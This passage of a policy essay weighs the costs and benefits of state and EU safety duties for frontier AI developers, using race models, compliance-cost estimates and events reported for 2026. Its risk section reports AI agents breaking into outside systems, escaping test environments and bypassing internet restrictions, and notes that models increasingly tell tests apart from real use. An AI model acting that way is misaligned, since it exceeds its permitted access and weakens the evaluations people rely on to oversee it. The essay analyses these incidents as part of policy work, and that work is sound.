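| 10 | 90 | −10 | No |
| 18 | 82 | −2 | No |
| 30 | 70 | +10 | Yes |

The more a large developer itself gains from a safety measure, the less a legal duty to take it costs the developer, and the less the duty is needed. If the measure costs 20, a developer that gains 30 would pay for it without a law. If the developer gains 18, the duty costs it only 2 on balance and secures 82 for others. If it gains 5, the duty costs it 15, and nobody would take the measure without the duty. A developer therefore can't consistently claim both that a duty is a heavy burden and that it would have done the same work anyway. At most, it can object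 to the added cost of proving to an official that it did the work.

Lawmakers don't know which row of the table applies. Imposing the duty wastes the cost of the paperwork if the true figure is 30, but leaving it out makes everyone together 80 worse off if the true figure is 10. That comparison favours the duty, but only for a measure that actually yields 100.

The last row also has a problem, because "the large developers" are several firms. If three equal firms share the gain of 30, each gets 10, so none will pay 20 alone. If they split the cost, each pays a little under 7 and comes out ahead. But if one drops out, the other two would each have to pay 10 to gain 10, and would be no better off than if they did nothing. Olson classed groups like this as intermediate. They are small enough for each member to notice what the others do, so they may reach an agreement, but nothing guarantees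 it.

Even a developer that gains enough to act alone will usually stop too soon. Suppose it can test a model for up to five weeks, at a cost of 20 a week, and the weeks prevent harm worth 100, 80, 50, 30 and 15 in turn. If the developer receives 30 percent of the benefit, the weeks are worth 30, 24, 15, 9 and 4.5 to it, so it tests for two weeks. It should test for four if everyone's benefit is counted. A law requiring the two extra weeks would cost the developer 40 and bring it 24 in benefit, while other people would gain 56. So a company's voluntary testing, however sincere, doesn't show that it tests enough.

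For a true catastrophe, the developer's share is probably much smaller than 30 percent, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a firm worth $50 billion built a model that contributed to an epidemic causing $1 trillion of damage, the firm would bear at most 5 percent of the loss before it went bankrupt. Many managers plainly care about the other 95 percent for moral reasons, but the company has no financial reason to prevent it.

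### How a race raises the price of acting alone

Besides costing the developer 20, a safety measure can delay its products. Suppose a developer would itself gain 30 from a measure, but the measure delays its next model by two months, during which rivals win customers worth 15. If the developer acts alone, it loses 5 overall. If its rivals had to take the same measure and wait just as long, no customers would move, and it would gain 10 overall. A company can therefore want a safety rule for the whole industry but decline to follow it alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites Microsoft, which asked for regulation that would make all companies reduce the risks of facial recognition.

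*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

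In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one in n cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), and no team can then do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

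| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

These percentages come from invented inputs and don't estimate the real odds. The important result is that more teams and more enmity make the outcome worse. Armstrong and his co-authors found one exception, in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take the risk of cutting corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

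The risk of disaster also rises as teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity (e) of 1 and μ set at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes less care when a rival is close behind.

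That result raises a doubt about laws that rely on publication, although the state laws mainly require developers to publish their precautions and require less disclosure of how capable their unreleased models are. A later study by Emery-Xu and others, reported in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), found instead that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when the rivalry is intense and cutting corners all but guarantees victory.

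In Jensen and his co-authors' own model, firms buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Safety may get harder to achieve as performance improves, and θ (theta) measures how much harder. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and that a firm quadruples both budgets. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 29 percent, because the extra safety spending doesn't make up for the added difficulty of making a stronger system safe. A rich developer may therefore spend more on safety than anyone else and still build a more dangerous system than its rivals.

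The size of a firm's lead matters too. When Jensen and colleagues modelled giving one firm very cheap computing power, the chance of a safe outcome approached certainty, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could spare resources for safety. A modest discount could make things worse, partly because firms without it neglected safety to catch up. Helping a firm that was only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival also often reduced safety. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising policy and that support conditional on passing a safety audit is probably much better.

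In both models, firms choose their own level of safety. A legal duty would limit that choice and could stop the covered firms from undercutting one another on safety. It would do less about an exempt firm close behind them, which could still cut corners and so put pressure on the leaders to do no more than the law requires.

### Where the race models break down

Armstrong's model has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a firm in fourth place can have a serious accident. In their main case, Jensen and colleagues let every firm add its own risk, but no firm in their model can enter or leave the race. They solved the model numerically for many sets of inputs and describe their results as robust observations, which are weaker than proofs.

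Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, doubt some of the premises. Being first isn't always an advantage, because a firm that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want and faces clearer regulation. If being first is worth little in AI, developers have little reason to skimp on safety for speed. They add that a race without a finish line still creates pressure as long as several firms are close together and being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they think this is false. Employees and investors care about other things too, and those concerns nearly always favour more caution.

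"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help rival firms cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a firm that cooperates alone loses little, a firm that cheats gains little, and everyone suffers if all of them cheat. Closely matched AI developers fit the last condition well, since a disaster would hurt them all, but they fit the third badly, because a developer that cooperates alone can lose customers to its rivals.

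### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule that the leading team follows in Armstrong's model when capabilities are public. The decision fits the theory very well, since the firm gave up a burdensome promise in circumstances where keeping it would have helped its rivals. Still, the change doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful. The new policy also commits it to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, and a firm can add an exception to a promise without intending to use it.

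In August, however, both leading companies slowed down, although the theory might suggest they would press on. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had found that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

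OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involves tool use. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company abandoned a public release planned for October. These were serious steps, because holding back a finished product while rivals sell theirs is expensive.

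The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer ever stops first. They are weaker evidence that developers would do enough voluntarily, because each pause followed an incident. After an incident, customers, courts and politicians hold the company responsible, so it gains more from being careful. In the example above, the developer's own gain would have risen from perhaps 10 to perhaps 30. Developers have less reason to guard against a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because the benefit of a precaution still falls mostly on strangers.

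The companies also acted when laws were already in place. California's statute applied, and the European Commission had gained its power to fine developers a little over two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. The companies might have done the same without either law, but we can't tell from what they did. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a developer decided against a pause and kept quiet about it.

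*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Neither company promised to slow down by itself. A developer loses little by admitting an evaluator, even if its rivals refuse to, but it could lose its position by slowing down alone.

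Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position implies that each large developer already gains enough from safety to look after it. Meta's delay supports him a little, but it doesn't show how long the delay should have been, and a single refusal may be enough to stop an agreement among a few close rivals.

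On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Olson's account of small groups would lead us to expect that so few firms could agree on a text, even though some are bitter rivals.

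The accord lacks a selective incentive. A company that signs and then does nothing loses no contract or licence and pays no fine, though it may lose some reputation if anyone finds out. Signing also requires little extra from a company that already had internal controls and had to prepare for an outside audit under Illinois law. It would be better evidence of voluntary restraint if a signatory delayed a profitable model because its auditor objected, before any accident and while its rivals went ahead.

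## What do the duties cost, and who ends up paying?

Compliance cost is the money and time a company spends to meet a legal duty. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an author at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, accuses supporters of safety laws of playing this cost down. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, calls the cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies and complains that opponents don't bother to estimate it. Both complaints are fair, because few people have published figures, and most of those cover smaller firms or different duties.

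### What people have estimated

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, written before the act had rules for general-purpose models, covers high-risk AI systems such as software that sorts job applications. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reports the assessment's figures for one such system as 20,000 to 30,000 euros for technical documentation and about 330,000 euros for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. A study of small and medium-sized firms on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimated 301,200 euros by one method and about 4 million euros by another that took a proportion of the AI market's value. These figures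 are rough at best, and none of them concerns a frontier model.

The EU's Code of Practice does not estimate the cost of its duties. It says only that the work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected SB 53 to cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year, mainly for eight staff, but gave no figure for developers. Legislators then narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They dropped a yearly independent audit that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes surely made the law cheaper for developers, but nobody seems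 to have worked out by how much.

The AEI author asked leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or $214,000 to $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. But the models had no company timesheets to work from, and New York has since replaced the text they read. No estimate seems to exist for Illinois, although its yearly audit is probably the most expensive new duty in the three state laws.

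### The one estimate for the largest models

Only The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, seems to have estimated the cost for the largest models. In December 2023 it estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff to test each model, for three months if the model was trained with 10^24 FLOP and a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on most models and three months on the largest. It expected 10 percent of the smallest models and 90 percent of the largest to fail the first outside evaluation and need a second.

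| Training compute | Extra internal tests | Outside evaluation | Paperwork | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Training compute rises a hundredfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the compliance cost less than doubles, because paperwork costs the same for every model and testing costs grow slowly. Investment in chips, staff and energy rises from 61 million euros to about 2 billion over the same range. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would take the same share from every firm, but a fixed cost takes a larger share from a smaller firm, so the same duty can be negligible for one developer and a burden for another.

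The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used these results to argue for them. Some of its assumptions raise the cost, such as San Francisco salaries, but others now look low. Thirty days of outside experts, at $90,000, is not much for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The percentages also look small partly because the investment includes the full price of chips that a developer can use again for its next model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) illustrates how much the counting rules matter with the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million, but left out the cost of a more powerful model that it had used to help train V3.

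SB 53 also adds less than the full cost of the practices it requires, because many frontier companies already followed them, as Anthropic wrote when it endorsed the bill. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they do so once or twice a year, but he gives no figures.

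### Paperwork, tests, security and delay

Paperwork is the cheapest part. Even AEI's upper figure is less than one and a half full-time employees.

The cost of an audit depends on how deeply the auditor investigates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels, which would eventually let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, aren't feasible yet. The Illinois audit should be fairly cheap because it is mainly a compliance check. The federal bill's verifier would need much more access and time because it would have to judge the precautions themselves.

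Security could be far more expensive, but no published estimate seems to cover it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. He thought companies might need help from their own country's security agencies to keep out a hostile state. The American state laws add little direct cost because they only require large developers to describe how they protect model weights. A developer also has its own reason to guard the weights, since a thief could copy its most valuable product.

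The cost of delay, by contrast, depends on how much the company sells. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $630 million a week, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, each week of delay would cost Anthropic about $63 million in sales. Not all of this is profit, since answering customers' requests takes computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts compute and infrastructure at $8.9 billion for the half-year, or 55 percent of revenue. That includes training, but even if all of it went on serving customers, each week of delay would still cost about $28 million after computing costs.

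The Future Society expected the internal tests of a 10^26 model to last more than five months. If Anthropic began them only after training and didn't release the model until they ended, it would lose nearly $1.5 billion in sales, roughly a thousand times what The Future Society thought all the work would cost. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, and at that rate the lost sales would double. Customers would also lose five months' use of a better model, a loss that doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

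A developer can avoid most of this delay by testing during training. The state laws require it to publish its report before or at release, but not to wait for anyone's approval. The federal bill's emergency orders could force a delay, but only in extreme cases. Delay also costs a developer less when its rivals have to wait too. Delay could cost almost nothing or far more than everything else together, depending on how much work a law adds after a model is otherwise ready. None of the published estimates includes this.

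### The same bill for two firms

Suppose paperwork, testing and an audit cost a developer $5 million a year, a little over three times The Future Society's figure for one model at 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this with Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026, doubled to make a year, and with the results of Ashgrove, the invented company that moved through the tiers earlier. Ashgrove has just passed the revenue threshold, with revenue of $520 million.

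| | Anthropic | Ashgrove |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $32.6 billion | $520 million |
| $5 million as a share of revenue | 0.015% | 0.96% |
| Yearly spending (compute and infrastructure for Anthropic, AI development for Ashgrove) | $17.9 billion | $350 million |
| $5 million as a share of that spending | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Sales lost per week of delay, if a new model adds 10% | $63 million | $1 million |

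As a share of revenue, the same bill is about 60 times larger for Ashgrove than for Anthropic. A week's delay, however, costs either company about 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. Anthropic would lose $5 million in sales in about half a day of delay, while Ashgrove would lose that much in five weeks. The largest developers therefore have more reason to worry about delay, and a firm just above the threshold has more reason to worry about fixed costs.

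The $5 million is a guess. If the true cost were twenty times higher, at $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.3 percent of its revenue and Ashgrove 19 percent. The largest developers could afford that, but a firm like Ashgrove could not.

This supports having some kind of revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave much the same reason for SB 53's two tiers, which put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. The committee was less careful in its analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. It called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. For a developer with one $100 million model, $5 million in compliance costs would equal 5 percent of the training cost, which is affordable but not trivial. Europe's single tier can put the full fixed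 cost on a start-up.

### Who finally pays

The company pays the bill, but it may recover the money from someone else. Its ability to do so depends largely on whether the cost grows with its sales. Suppose a chatbot company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 a month to serve. It makes $12 million a month. If it charged $21, it would lose a tenth of its subscribers and make $11.7 million, so it charges $20. Then a law adds $300,000 a month in paperwork costs. The company now makes $11.7 million at the old price and would make $11.4 million at the higher one, so it still charges $20 and its shareholders bear the whole cost.

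If the law instead requires the company to monitor every conversation, at a cost of $4 per subscriber per month, its monthly profit is $8 million at a price of $20 and $8.1 million at $21, so it raises the price to $21. The customers who stay pay $1 more a month, a quarter of the added cost, and the shareholders lose $3.9 million a month.

Most of the American duties resemble the paperwork. A framework or an audit costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand users or a hundred million, so shareholders will probably bear most of the cost at first. Large customers can also resist a price rise. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over the past year, and the company warned investors that it depends heavily on relatively few customers. Even if Anthropic passed on the whole $5 million in proportion to each customer's spending, a customer spending $100,000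 a year would pay about $15 more.

In the long run, investors may put less money into a business that earns less, which may raise prices. Sums like these are too small to have that effect on the largest developers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, so for now its investors would cover any new cost, but it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its net loss of $80.7 billion doesn't mean it is short of money, because about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

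Workers could lose out if a firm with a tight budget, such as Ashgrove, hired fewer people or moved engineers from products to compliance. Other staff are more exposed than researchers with rare skills, who can easily leave. The duties also create work for testers, lawyers and auditors. Taxpayers cover part of the cost too, because a profitable American company deducts compliance spending from its taxable income. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a $5 million bill costs its shareholders $3.95 million.

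Californian taxpayers also pay the officials who run SB 53, while New York and Illinois charge large developers for supervision. If New York's supervision cost $2 million a year and five firms split it equally, each would owe $400,000. Conclusions about costs passed on to customers or staff rest on how prices and wages usually respond to costs, because no published study seems to have traced the cost of AI safety duties that far.

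### The $600 billion estimate

A far larger figure, often cited in the debate over state laws, comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google (CFO Dive). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from lower purchasing costs as federal contractors become more productive, and $561 billion from extra tax revenue as AI speeds up economic growth. S&P Global (2025) describes the policy behind the estimate as a ten-year pause on state rules.

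The estimate measures a gain to the federal budget and excludes frontier developers' compliance costs. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counts 131 enacted in 2025 alone, while only three states have frontier safety acts. Because the total is the sum of the two gains, it leaves out any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

About 94 percent of the total depends on the assumed growth. If the federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, the $561 billion tax gain requires about $3.3 trillion of extra output over ten years, all of it due to the absence of state rules. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and that no independent estimate supports it. In another calculation, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated the total at no more than $269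 billion, with a larger saving on purchases and less than half the tax gain.

An estimate would be relevant to the frontier laws only if it measured how much more slowly businesses adopt AI because a few developers publish frameworks and report incidents. A long delay to new models could slow adoption somewhat, but a bill of $5 million, or even $100 million, for a company with revenue of $32.6 billion almost certainly would not.

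## How large and how certain must the benefit be?

A safety duty is worth its cost if it prevents more harm in an average year than it costs. The harm prevented in an average year is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its yearly probability. If a sprinkler system costs a warehouse $10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million fire from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it prevents $25,000 of damage in an average year. The system is worth its cost even though there is no fire in most years. A duty that passes this test may still be unfair to the firms that carry it.

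Dividing the cost of a duty by the size of the harm reverses the calculation and gives the smallest fall in the harm's probability that makes the duty worthwhile. The table shows this minimum for duties that cost all frontier developers together $300 million a year. That figure is invented and probably high. The earlier guess for one firm's paperwork, testing and audit was $5 million, which would come to $50 million for ten developers.

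| Size of the harm | Fall in yearly probability needed | Fall needed if the duty has a one-in-ten chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 percentage points | 300 points (impossible) |
| $100 billion | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.003 points | 0.03 points |

The first row matters because the state laws count a loss of just over a billion dollars as a catastrophe. The duties could lower the yearly probability of such a loss by 30 points only if it were at least 30 percent without them, which would mean a billion-dollar AI disaster about every three years. Even if the duties cost only $50 million a year, they would have to lower the probability by 5 points to break even. So the case for the laws depends mostly on disasters far larger than the smallest ones they cover.

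The last column accounts for the chance that the duty does nothing. If published safety frameworks have a one-in-ten chance of changing what developers do, they must reduce risk ten times as much when they work to justify the same cost. For the billion-dollar harm, the probability would have to fall by 300 percentage points, which is impossible. The duty could still be worth its cost in the other two cases, but in the $100 billion case only if the yearly risk is at least 3 percent.

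The same duties can also guard against several kinds of disaster. Suppose they lower the yearly probability of a $1 billion disaster by 5 percentage points, a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 points and a $10 trillion disaster by 0.001 points. Each reduction alone prevents less harm than the duties cost, but together they prevent an average of $350 million of harm a year, which is more than the cost.

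### Whose losses go into the sum

Few regulators seem to have done a systematic calculation of this kind, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Regulators can also look at the risks people already accept in their own lives, or copy another industry's standard. Maritime regulators took theirs from aviation, which has good accident statistics. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. For AI, this method would allow more deaths as sales grew, and it would not count the benefit of a scientific discovery that nobody pays for.

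The answer also depends on whose losses count. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI laws impose costs well beyond the state's borders that far outweigh the local benefits. Their publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules. The local benefit may indeed be small. California has about 39 million of the world's 8 billion people, or roughly one in 200. If a $10 trillion disaster hurt everyone equally, Californians would lose $50 billion. If only their losses counted, a $300 million law would have to lower the yearly probability of such a disaster by 0.6 percentage points to pay for itself, compared with 0.003 if everyone's losses counted.

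But that comparison counts the whole cost and only a two-hundredth of the benefit. Shareholders will probably bear most of the cost, and they too live in many places. A fair comparison counts either everyone or only Californians on both sides, and either way the result moves back towards the figures in the table.

### Is the risk real?

Models have already done, on a small scale, some of what the laws aim to prevent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such break-ins during tests, as described earlier. A press release from California's governor, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*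 (2026), refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The governor was promoting stricter rules, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

A sceptic can fairly blame many of these incidents on badly built tests. A model taking a hacking test is told to break into something, and if the testers leave a way out of the test environment, the model may use it. Breaking into a database also takes different abilities from starting an epidemic. But a badly built test is the sort of ordinary mistake that could precede something worse. The incidents show that developers' barriers fail, but not how often a failure would lead to mass casualties.

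Developers have also reported worrying abilities in their own models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, gives several examples from that year. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google thought that a version of Gemini due within months might reach its critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and a company may want its product to sound powerful.

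The broadest review is the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025. The evidence on cyberattacks was the firmest. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. For biological weapons, the reviewers found it hard to say how much of a barrier getting materials still was. They judged that existing systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The break-ins of 2026 came later and, as far as anyone has disclosed, fell short of that definition.

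*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasts are for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. At least one of the assumed abilities may already be close to real, since Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

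The second study, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models a lone attacker. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion of harm, a year. Duties costing $300 million would cover their cost if they removed 0.3 percent of that added risk. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of working, they would need to remove 3 percent when they did work.

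Both studies are careful guesses about conditions that may not hold, and the best experimental evidence so far points slightly the other way. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. The generalist forecasters had predicted the results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason to be wary of the experts' figures in the first study. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

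Experts disagree about how soon to expect the harms for which evidence is still growing, such as AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some think these harms are decades away and others think they could arrive within months. Bommasani and colleagues recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people already face from older tools such as search engines. The biological forecasts are meant to measure this by comparing the risk with and without stronger models.

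Some critics object less to the probabilities than to the benefits that regulation would delay or prevent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis as an opponent. He sees an "overwhelming" case against regulating AI for existential risk now, because the rules would get in the way of enormous benefits. If safety duties slowed progress enough to cost society $30 billion a year, then to break even they would have to lower the annual probability of a $100 billion disaster by 30 percentage points, or that of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.3 points. This is a serious objection to a long mandatory pause, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish a document.

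### Do the duties reduce it?

There is much less evidence on this second question. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence of whether AI risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because too few people report incidents or monitor the results. Without a record of how often incidents happened before a new rule, nobody can tell whether the rule has reduced them.

The best evidence that frameworks change conduct comes from the safeguards that several developers added in 2025. They had written down in advance what they would do if a model came close to a dangerous ability, and when tests couldn't rule that out, they applied stricter protection. Their written promises therefore affected what they did, at least in those cases, but they had made the promises voluntarily and chosen the thresholds themselves. No established mechanism lets an outsider check, before release, a developer's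 decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies' commitments in their frameworks also differ widely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of any model at the "critical" level until its safeguards met a set standard. NVIDIA's required a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval for models with the highest risk score. A legal duty to follow one's own framework could therefore stop work at OpenAI but require only a review at NVIDIA.

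California's law also has an enforcement problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, and must rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but even Governor Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the law only partial credit for transparency. The law will produce plenty of disclosure, but it includes no way to check whether anyone understands or uses what developers disclose.

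Outsiders can't yet judge the incident reports. The first annual summaries are due in 2027, and California will publish them in anonymous, aggregated form, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Brundage and colleagues list several ways an audit can fail. Developers can often influence the timing, scope and publication of an outside assessment. Auditors may merely tick boxes, and an accurate conclusion can become misleading within weeks because developers keep changing their models.

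Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This problem weakens developers' own assessments as much as auditors'.

Supporters of regulation often point to other industries. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as regulation that served both innovation and public trust. Those rules act on the product itself, so a seat belt protects passengers whether or not anyone has read the rule, whereas a published framework protects people only if somebody acts on it. They also cite the tobacco companies that suppressed independent research. That case is closer to the disclosure laws, but it is better evidence of the harm secrecy can do than of how much a disclosure law helps.

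Some economists have modeled the effect of stricter rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes three companies racing through 18 months of very fast progress, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under a "safety-case" regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to 40 percent. The paper takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate.

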